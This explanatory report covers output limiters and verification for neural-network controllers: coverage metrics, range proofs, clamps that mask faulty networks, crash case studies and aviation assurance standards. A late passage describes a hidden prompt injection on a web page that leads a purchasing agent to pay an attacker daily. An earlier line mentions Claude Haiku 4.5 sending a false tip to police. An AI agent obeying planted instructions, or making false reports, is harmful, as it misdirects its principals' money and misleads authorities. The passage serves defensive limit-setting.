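For ordinary software, testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Researchers have proposed similar measures for the values inside a network. A neuron is one of the units that make up a layer, such as each of the two ReLUs in the small network. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of neuron limits that the tests have exceeded, where the limits are the lowest and highest values that each neuron reached on the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image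 Recognition via Coverage Test*, give the formula:

coverage = (neurons pushed below their lowest training value + neurons pushed above their highest) / (2 × number of neurons)

If the small network's training data covered all of 0 to 1, both of its ReLUs ranged from 0 to 1. A test at x = 1.1 raises the first ReLU to 1.2, and a test at x = −0.1 raises the second to 1.2. Coverage is then 2 / 4 = 50%, the most this network can reach, because a ReLU never goes below zero. Both tests give an output of −0.2, which is within the limit of 0.8. The input x = 0.5 breaks the limit, but it sets both ReLUs to 0, so it adds nothing to the coverage.

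The measure therefore shows how far the tests have moved the network from its training conditions. This is somewhat useful because a network's predictions are less reliable away from those conditions, and a neuron outside its usual range may be a sign of an unfamiliar input. However, many unfamiliar inputs never occur in practice, and a network can also fail on familiar ones.

There is little evidence that tests with higher neuron boundary coverage find more faults. Li and colleagues studied how coverage varies with a network's depth and each measure's settings, rather than whether it helps find faults. In their results, the choice of threshold greatly affected plain neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one test. The same tests covered 88% of the neurons in an 11-layer network at a threshold of 0.3, and 21% at 0.9.

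Duan and colleagues provide some evidence against using plain neuron coverage as a guide. The table compares BayesWarp with the earlier tool that found the most failures on each network.

| Network | Failures, earlier tool | Failures, BayesWarp | Neuron coverage, earlier tool | Neuron coverage, BayesWarp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 1,648 | 3,829 | 71% | 60% |
| ResNet18 (small photos) | 4,088 | 5,265 | 68% | 55% |
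| VGG19 (large photos) | 4,633 | 5,754 | 55% | 42% |

BayesWarp found more failures while activating fewer neurons. It did better on a measure that counts only the neurons with the most influence on the decision, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure resembles how their tool chooses where to change an image. They did not test neuron boundary coverage. On this evidence, high boundary coverage is no reason to stop testing, though testers might use low coverage to find further inputs to try.

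### Proving the range of the output

A search that finds no breach doesn't prove that none exists. Output-range verification aims to prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a given region, including untested ones.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, give the rule for a layer of a network:

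lower bound = (positive weights × lower bounds of the inputs) + (negative weights × upper bounds of the inputs) + constant

The upper bound swaps the two kinds of input bound. Because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the software can apply it to each bound separately. For the small network with x between 0 and 1, the calculation is:

1. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLUs, both values lie between 0 and 1.
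3. The output is at least 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The result, −1 to 1, is correct but too wide, since the true range is 0 to 1. An output of −1 would need both ReLUs to equal 1, which requires x to be 1 and 0 at the same time. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it treats the two values as unrelated. If the specification requires an output of at least −0.5, the check is inconclusive, even though the network satisfies the requirement.

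Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The upper half gives the same bounds, and together they prove the exact range. Splitting at 0.4 instead would give a lower bound of −0.2 for the upper part, which is enough to prove the −0.5 requirement but not the exact range.

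Sloping lines can give tighter bounds than constants. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU never exceeds x and the second never exceeds 1 − x, so the output is at least 1 − x − (1 − x) = 0. This calculation doesn't require splitting the problem. Many current verifiers calculate lines like these for every layer and split the problem only where the bounds are still too loose.

This network doesn't always stay below 0.8, so no method can prove that it does. In such a case, a verifier searches for a counterexample, such as x = 0.5, which anyone can check by running the network once.

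Splitting can take a great deal of computation. Each ReLU is either zero or active, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle most of these at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the main part of the 2026 competition by solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. A problem counted as solved if the tool either proved the property or found a valid counterexample within the time limit. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

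The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | What the tool had to check | Parameters in the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | Whether one output stays above or below a number | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Collins RUL | Estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life, including whether they stay in an expected range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
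| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | Whether an image keeps its label when pixels change slightly | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | The same | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Challenging certified training | The same | Not listed | 38 of 60 |

Several tools solved every problem in the first two sets, which are the closest to an output-range check, so such proofs are practical for many small controllers. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days to solve.

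A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which keeps the input region small, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on how contributors chose the problems. They left out the easy transformer problems, and half or more of the certified-training problems had taken α,β-CROWN over 100 seconds in earlier runs.

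None of the main problem sets includes a model that generates text. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a useful property such as "never makes a false statement" has no simple definition as a region of outputs.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case and Vibecheck had none. One early-stage tool had 955, most of them probably caused by a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

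A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Its proofs may be correct, but the score can't confirm this because the set's creators had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problem sets. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

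### The gap between a proof and the deployed network

Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the limit is 0.6, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would show that the sum is within it, but the sum a computer gets by adding from left to right is above it.

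Ladner and colleagues describe how this affected the competition. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so they could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's "counterexample" to it as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it met the specification exactly when the organisers ran the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that had proved the property. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a result very close to a limit could still change on another computer.

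An engineer can allow for rounding error by leaving a margin, for example by proving that the output stays below 9.99 when the limit is 10. The margin must be larger than the greatest possible rounding error, which grows with the number of operations and is much larger in 16-bit formats. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, account for rounding themselves.

The proof must also apply to the network that the system runs. Converting the weights to a smaller format after the proof produces a slightly different network, and so does any retraining. A clamp at the output is much less sensitive to these changes. Taking a minimum or maximum selects one of the existing numbers without rounding, so the clamp still enforces the limit exactly as the computer stores it.

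### How a clamp can hide a faulty network

If a verifier checks the network and its clamp together, a range proof becomes trivial, because the last step restricts any bounds calculated for the raw output to the clamp's limits. The proof would succeed even for random weights or a network that always outputs a million, so it verifies the clamp but provides no evidence about the network.

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, use this effect deliberately. They place a clamp just before a network's last layer, and simple auxiliary models set its limits. Suppose the clamp keeps two internal values, a and b, between 0 and 1, and the last layer calculates

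y = 3a − 2b + 1

The output then lies between −1 and 4, however complicated the earlier layers are. A verifier only has to check the last layer and the auxiliary models, so the size of the main network hardly affects how much work the proof takes. During training, the software adjusts the last layer until the required property holds. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate than those produced by the comparison methods. Like any constraint built into a network, this guarantee can't show that the outputs are right.

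A clamp can hide faults from ordinary tests in the same way. If the small network has a clamp at 0.8, its output is 0.8 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. This looks like a sensible plateau, and the peak is visible only in the raw output.

A complete failure can also look acceptable. Suppose a valve should be fully open, at 100%, in 95 of 100 test cases. After a bad training run, the network outputs 900 every time, and the clamp reduces it to 100. The system gets 95% of the cases right and never breaks a limit, even though the network no longer responds to its inputs.

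### Testing the raw output and logging the limiter

Testers should therefore run each accuracy test and search twice, once on the raw output and once on the command that the limiter sends. If the limit is part of the network's last layer, they need to record the value just before the limit is applied. The table shows how two versions of a network might compare over 100,000 test inputs with a permitted range of −10 to 10.

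| Measurement | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commands sent outside the range | 0 | 0 |
| Raw outputs outside the range | 20 | 3,000 |
| Largest raw output | 10.4 | 900 |

You can't tell the two versions apart from the first row. The other rows show that something has gone wrong with the new version, probably before it causes an obvious problem.

The same measurements are useful once the system is running. Whenever the limiter intervenes, the software should record the time, inputs, raw output, command sent and limit involved.

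The rate of interventions means little without a baseline. For example, ECMWF's built-in limit on negative rain may act correctly on many dry days. A change in the rate is more informative. If a limiter usually acts on 1 command in 1,000, an engineer would expect about 10 interventions in 10,000 commands, and 40 would justify an investigation. Interventions also tend to come in runs. One broken sensor can cause thousands in a row, so the log should record separate episodes as well as individual commands.

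A range proof for the raw output makes the log more useful. Suppose a verifier proves that the raw output stays between −9.2 and 9.6 for every input within the operating conditions. Then the limiter should never act under those conditions. A single intervention would mean that an input was outside the operating conditions, that the deployed network differs from the verified one, or that the proof or the limiter is wrong. Each of these needs attention, even though the command that reached the machine was within its limits.

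A log with no interventions is weaker evidence. If 10,000 independent commands produce none, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. The log may also be broken, so testers should occasionally inject an out-of-range value on a test system and check that the log records it. Even a working log doesn't record in-range errors.

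## When do output limits fail to prevent harm, or cause it?

A limiter fails to prevent harm when the harmful command lies within its limits, as with the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. It can also cause harm by blocking a necessary command or switching to a dangerous fallback.

### How much risk remains behind a limiter

For a rough estimate, an engineer can separate a network's harmful errors into those outside the permitted range and those inside it:

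remaining risk = (out-of-range errors × chance that the limiter fails) + harmful in-range errors

Suppose a network makes one harmful error every 1,000 hours, or 0.001 per hour, that 90% of these errors are out of range, and that the limiter fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The limiter then lets through 0.0009 × 0.0001 = 0.00000009 out-of-range errors per hour and all of the in-range errors, which occur at 0.0001 per hour.

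The total is about 0.0001 harmful errors per hour, or one every 10,000 hours, and in-range errors account for more than 99.9% of it. A limiter that failed only once in a million times would lower the total by less than 0.1%, while halving the in-range errors would lower it by about half.

This estimate assumes that an out-of-range error is harmless once the limiter has acted. That is often too optimistic for a clamp, which replaces an out-of-range command with the most extreme permitted one. If 5% of clamped commands still cause harm, they add 0.000045 harmful commands per hour, almost half as many as the in-range errors.

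Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a fuller formula for a complex system with a simple monitor that steps in when something goes wrong:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F₂ × P₂)

The first half of the formula covers failures that the monitor misses. The loss from each is c₁, F is how often the complex system fails, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. The second half covers needless interventions. The loss from each is c₂, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause them, and F₂ is how often they happen if it does. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed failures and needless interventions caused by parts that the system and its monitor share, such as sensors. The formula assumes that the monitor checks the right property, so an engineer has to add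 the risk from harmful errors within the allowed range separately.

### What a limiter does well

In the example above, the limiter removes about 90% of the harmful errors, and probably the worst ones. If an out-of-range error does 100 times as much damage on average as an in-range one, the limiter cuts expected damage by about 99.9%.

Limiting the size of errors can help a great deal even when many errors go undetected. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) studied memory faults that flip bits in a network's stored numbers. In the bfloat16 format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Their method stores a short code that lets the hardware recover each number's correct range. If a fault moves a number into a different range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the correct one.

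Without this protection, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its accuracy in most test runs when one bit in a billion flipped. With it, the model still worked well when one bit in a million flipped. The method ignores faults that leave a number in its original range. Networks tolerate such small numerical errors, but the machines they control may not. For example, steering 2 degrees left instead of 2 degrees right is a small error, but it may put a car in the path of oncoming traffic.

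A limiter is also simple enough to check thoroughly, which makes its reliability easier to estimate. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two complex controllers fails in 10% of those and in no others. Each controller then fails in 1 situation in 1,000. If their failures within the hard situations are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 situation in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in a million, which is too low because both controllers fail only in the hard situations.

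Littlewood and Rushby show that if one of two components is so simple that it may have no dangerous flaws at all, the chance that it has any can be multiplied by the complex component's failure rate to give an upper limit on the combined failure rate. The multiplication is valid because a flaw in the simple component doesn't make the complex one more likely to fail. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the combined rate is at most a thousandth of the complex component's rate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and uses no software.

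Retraining the network doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the limiter, so that part of the argument still holds. But retraining may change how often the network fails and what share of its errors fall in range, so the overall risk needs a new estimate.

### What tighter limits cost

Narrowing the range reduces in-range errors. Suppose a network steers a car at 20 m/s (45 mph), and a clamp limits the car's sideways acceleration. At speed v, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r to follow a bend of radius r. The table shows how much a tighter limit slows the effect of a steering fault on a straight road, and which bends the car can still follow.

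| Limit on sideways acceleration | Time for a fault to move the car 1 metre sideways | Tightest bend the car can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.7 seconds | 100 m radius |
| 1 m/s² | 1.4 seconds | 400 m radius |
| 0.25 m/s² | 2.8 seconds | 1,600 m radius |

Making the limit 16 times tighter gives a driver only about two more seconds to react, and the car can no longer follow most ordinary bends at that speed.

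The risk estimate should also include the harm a limit causes by blocking necessary actions. Suppose a tighter limit halves the harmful in-range errors, from 0.0001 to 0.00005 per hour, but blocks a necessary swerve once every 1,000 hours. If one in ten blocked swerves leads to harm, that adds 0.0001 per hour. The total rate of harm then rises from 0.0001 to 0.00015 per hour, so the tighter limit makes the car more dangerous.

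A limit that depends on the car's state can do better, for example by permitting 4 m/s² on a bend and much less on a straight road. A safety filter, which keeps a system within its safe set, could also permit a swerve on a straight road when the next lane is empty. In theory, a filter need not reduce performance, since Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained with a perfect filter can do as well as any safe agent. Real filters are less precise, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most are all-or-nothing and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a filter should intervene.

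### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The limits in this case applied to the braking commands of the whole driving system rather than directly to a neural network's output. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, describes these limits in detail.

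The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², although the car was capable of about 9 m/s² on that road. It could also increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed these steps:

1. It held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During this time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It gave the human operator no alert.
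2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake as hard as the limits allowed merely to make the crash less severe.

Uber said it added the one-second wait because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency.

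| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
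| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It predicted a bicycle fully in the car's path, and the one-second wait began |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The wait ended, the alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel, which switched the system off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software's perception of the road caused much of the delay. Each time it changed the woman's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact.

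### How much the limits contributed

A rough calculation shows what earlier or harder braking might have done. It assumes that the brakes start to act 1.2 seconds before the original time of impact, with the car travelling at 19.3 m/s. It ignores the extra time the woman would have had to walk clear.

| Braking | Speed after 22 metres |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
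| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| Up to 9 m/s², reached in 0.3 seconds | 12 mph |

Removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because the limit on how fast braking could increase was so strict. Relaxing that limit as well would have made a large difference, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at 24 mph than at 39 mph. Once the wait was over, the rule against braking to lessen a crash hardly mattered, because even braking that increased at 20 m/s³ would have reduced the speed by less than 1 mph in the last 0.2 seconds.

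Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking system, but that system was off whenever Uber's was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

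The limits were not the sole cause of the crash, or even the main one. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The NTSB also listed contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to deal with their tendency to rely too much on automation
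- the woman's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while drugs impaired her
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, where false alarms are likely. But it concluded that preventing the system from braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

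### False alarms and missed emergencies

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show how many of the collisions followed needless braking.

Braking immediately is worthwhile if

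p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, B is the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and C is the harm that needless braking would cause. If B is 100 times C, the car should brake whenever p is above about 1%. Waiting for a second raises p, since some false alarms clear up, but it also reduces B, because the car has less room to stop. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres during the wait, and almost nothing remained for braking to prevent.

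A state-dependent limit could ease this conflict. Needless braking does little harm on an empty road, so the software could permit harder braking when nothing is close behind. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car had two rear-facing radars that could have detected vehicles behind it, though they could miss one.

Uber eventually removed the wait, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how fast braking could increase, to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had resumed testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. A car at that speed stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so its software doesn't have to react to hazards as far ahead.

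Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because this version included several other changes, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the limits. It suggests that better perception would have made emergency braking unnecessary.

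### A plausible limit that was wrong in a stall

A limit that is almost always right can still fail in an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, because an airliner doesn't normally roll that fast. During the stalls, the aircraft did roll that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

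The monitor worked as specified, so it would have passed boundary tests at 39, 40 and 41 degrees per second. A stricter limit would have triggered the reset even more easily, and a looser one would have let more faulty data through.

The software could not safely relax the limit during a stall, because it would first have to detect the stall from data that was already suspect. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better monitor was possible with the information available. They suggest redesigning the system instead, for example by adding checksums, which are short codes used to check whether data changed on its way through the aircraft. A checksum can distinguish a corrupted message from an unusual but correct one, although it can't detect that a sensor measured the wrong value.

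### When the limiter and the network share a sensor

Unlike a fixed clamp, a state-dependent limit needs a sensor. If the limiter and the network share a sensor, one fault can make both the limit and the network's output wrong.

The vehicle in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a working filter would apply the brakes before the vehicle came within 30 metres of the wall. If the speed sensor wrongly reads 10 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 10 metres and lets the network continue. The network receives the same wrong speed, so it may not brake either.

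Such faults can add more risk than the limiter's own failures. An undetected sensor fault that causes harm once in 100,000 hours adds 0.00001 per hour to the risk. In the earlier example, failures of the limiter added 0.00000009 per hour, less than a hundredth as much.

Extra sensors reduce this risk if the software can identify which one is wrong. The Airbus A330 has three units that measure, among other things, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008, one unit began sending false spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the spikes got past the flight computers, which ran conventional software.

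The computers normally averaged the readings of the first two units. If either reading differed too much from those of the other two units, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured.

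This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus later redesigned the software. Comparing sensors can therefore work extremely well, though not perfectly. The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did not compare sensors and acted on a false reading from one of them.

A monitor with its own sensors can still depend on the system it checks. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the fuel pumps, and a fault prevented the commands of the one in charge from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed.

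Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would probably have revealed the problem much earlier with few false alarms. In this case, monitoring a better property would have helped more than tightening the limit on the fuel level.

### When the fallback causes the harm

A fallback command can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to Koopman's (2024) reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the taxi hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

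The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. The taxi stopped only because the software detected that its wheels were slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, so the fallback apparently worked as designed, in a situation its designers had not allowed for.

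Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that a taxi with the new version would have remained stationary after this collision.

Stopping can cause harm too, especially when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary taxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake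 or fire.

Suppose 20 employees can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 1,000 taxis each send a request every 50 minutes, 20 requests arrive each minute and the employees can easily answer them all. If a power cut makes each taxi send a request every 10 minutes, 100 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. Testing one taxi at a time would not reveal this backlog.

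The fallback could also depend on the state. For example, the car could stay still if someone may be under it, pull over after a minor side impact, and proceed carefully at a dark junction. This would probably be safer than using one response for everything, but the software would have to identify the situation correctly. The Cruise taxi chose the wrong response because it misidentified the situation.

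### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The risk estimate at the start of this section treats errors as accidents that happen at a certain rate. However, an attacker can look for an input that causes an error, such as a pattern on a road sign, and use it repeatedly. This is possible even when the fault affects only one input in ten million and may almost never occur by chance.

A limiter still restricts what the attacker can achieve. Without one, a manipulated steering network could turn the wheels as far as they go. If sideways acceleration is limited to 1 m/s², the attacker can still choose the worse direction and hold the acceleration at that limit, which would move the car a metre sideways in 1.4 seconds. A safety filter with its own sensors could keep the car in its lane, unless the attacker can deceive those sensors as well.

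The same applies to software agents. Suppose the office-supplies agent described earlier, which is capped at $200 a day, reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions. If the agent follows them, the attacker can receive $200 in valid payments every day. Over ten days the loss can reach $2,000, no matter how rarely the agent makes mistakes on ordinary pages.

To set limits against an attacker, an engineer should therefore assume that the network always produces the worst permitted output, and check whether the resulting harm is acceptable. If $200 a day is too much, the company can lower the cap, but the agent may then be unable to place a large order when stocks run out. A list of approved suppliers would block payments to the attacker's account whatever the cap, but the agent could not use a new supplier until someone added it to the list.

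## How much do safety standards let a limiter stand in for trust in the network?

If even the worst output a limiter permits is harmless, the network behind it hardly needs testing for safety. Few real systems meet that condition, so regulators must also decide how much evidence about the network to demand. Aviation has some of the most detailed answers, but its regulators and standards bodies disagree about several.

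### Assurance levels

Aviation regulators expect failures with worse effects to be rarer. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a chip will break, but software mistakes don't occur at random in the same way. Each piece of software therefore gets an assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must specify, build and test it.

The table shows the four levels that have requirements. The rates are guide figures for large aeroplanes, and the last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

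| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How often the failure may occur | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Once in 1 billion flight hours | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | Once in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Once in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload | Once in 1,000 | 26 |

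Level A software has been through the strictest process, but nobody has confirmed by measurement that it fails only once in a billion hours. For neural networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants measurements as well as process. When the safety assessment relies on numbers, EASA asks developers to estimate cautiously, from test results, how often each type of failure will occur (Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, 2024).

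### A strict limiter and a less strict network

Suppose a network proposes pitch commands for an unmanned cargo aircraft, and a steep nose-down command near the ground would be catastrophic. If the network acted alone, it would need level A. As in the Simplex design, the engineers add a limiter that checks every command and hands control to a conventional autopilot if one is unsafe. A catastrophe now requires both a bad command from the network and a limiter that lets it through.

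If the two parts are independent, ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows one to have level A and the other a lower level, though no lower than C. The engineers would give level A to the limiter and the autopilot, which are simple enough to check thoroughly, and level C to the network.

The network's level must also match the harm it can cause while the limiter is working. If losing the network's commands would be hazardous, the network needs level B, however good the limiter is.

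The lower level is justified only if no single fault can make both the network and the limiter fail. A shared sensor is an obvious weakness. A shared processor is another, because a slow calculation in the network can delay the limiter's check. If the engineers used the same wrong figure for the aircraft's weight to train the network and to set the limits, both will be wrong in the same situations. ARP4754 therefore distinguishes between independent requirements and independent development, and an assessor would look for both.

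### What the main documents accept

The US standards body ASTM goes furthest in letting a limiter replace evidence about the network. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (F3269, 2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, presents "run-time assurance" as an alternative to conventional assurance. A safety monitor watches a complex function, which can be a network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, and switches to a recovery function when necessary. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets.

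The protection applies only where the system has coverage, which ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines as the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. Suppose the cargo aircraft's monitor can detect a dangerous descent at any height, but the recovery manoeuvre needs 100 metres of height. The system then has no coverage below 100 metres, including the end of every landing.

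EASA is more restrictive. It applies its rules to the "constituent", meaning the network together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Initially, EASA will accept a constituent only if nothing in it is at level A or B. It also doesn't let developers lower the level of any item within the constituent, so a clamp in the network's last layer can't justify a lower level for the rest of the network. But EASA lets developers use ARP4754 to assign a level to the whole constituent, so a separate limiter outside it could apparently still lower the network to level C. If losing the network would be hazardous, the network needs level B, and EASA would not yet accept the design.

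EASA also allows a monitor and backup to compensate for incomplete evidence about how the network learned or why it gives a particular output, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. The more critical the network's task, the more likely EASA is to expect a monitor and backup in addition to the other evidence.

A future standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is similarly cautious. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, developers can't use it for airborne systems above level C. For air traffic control software, which has its own scales, the draft allows use one level above EASA's initial limit. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That excludes both controllers trained by reinforcement learning and NASA's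 F-15 networks, which kept learning in flight.

Two documents cover similar material outside aviation. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI and functional safety across industries, describes using a supervising function to keep an AI system within safe limits. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can contain them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts two road-vehicle safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault because a system's design isn't good enough for the situation. In-range errors often fall under ISO 21448, so a limiter that catches hardovers addresses only part of the problem.

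### What is binding in late 2026

Most of these documents are guidance or drafts.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation safety regulation and AI Act | In force, with some AI Act duties still to come | Binding |
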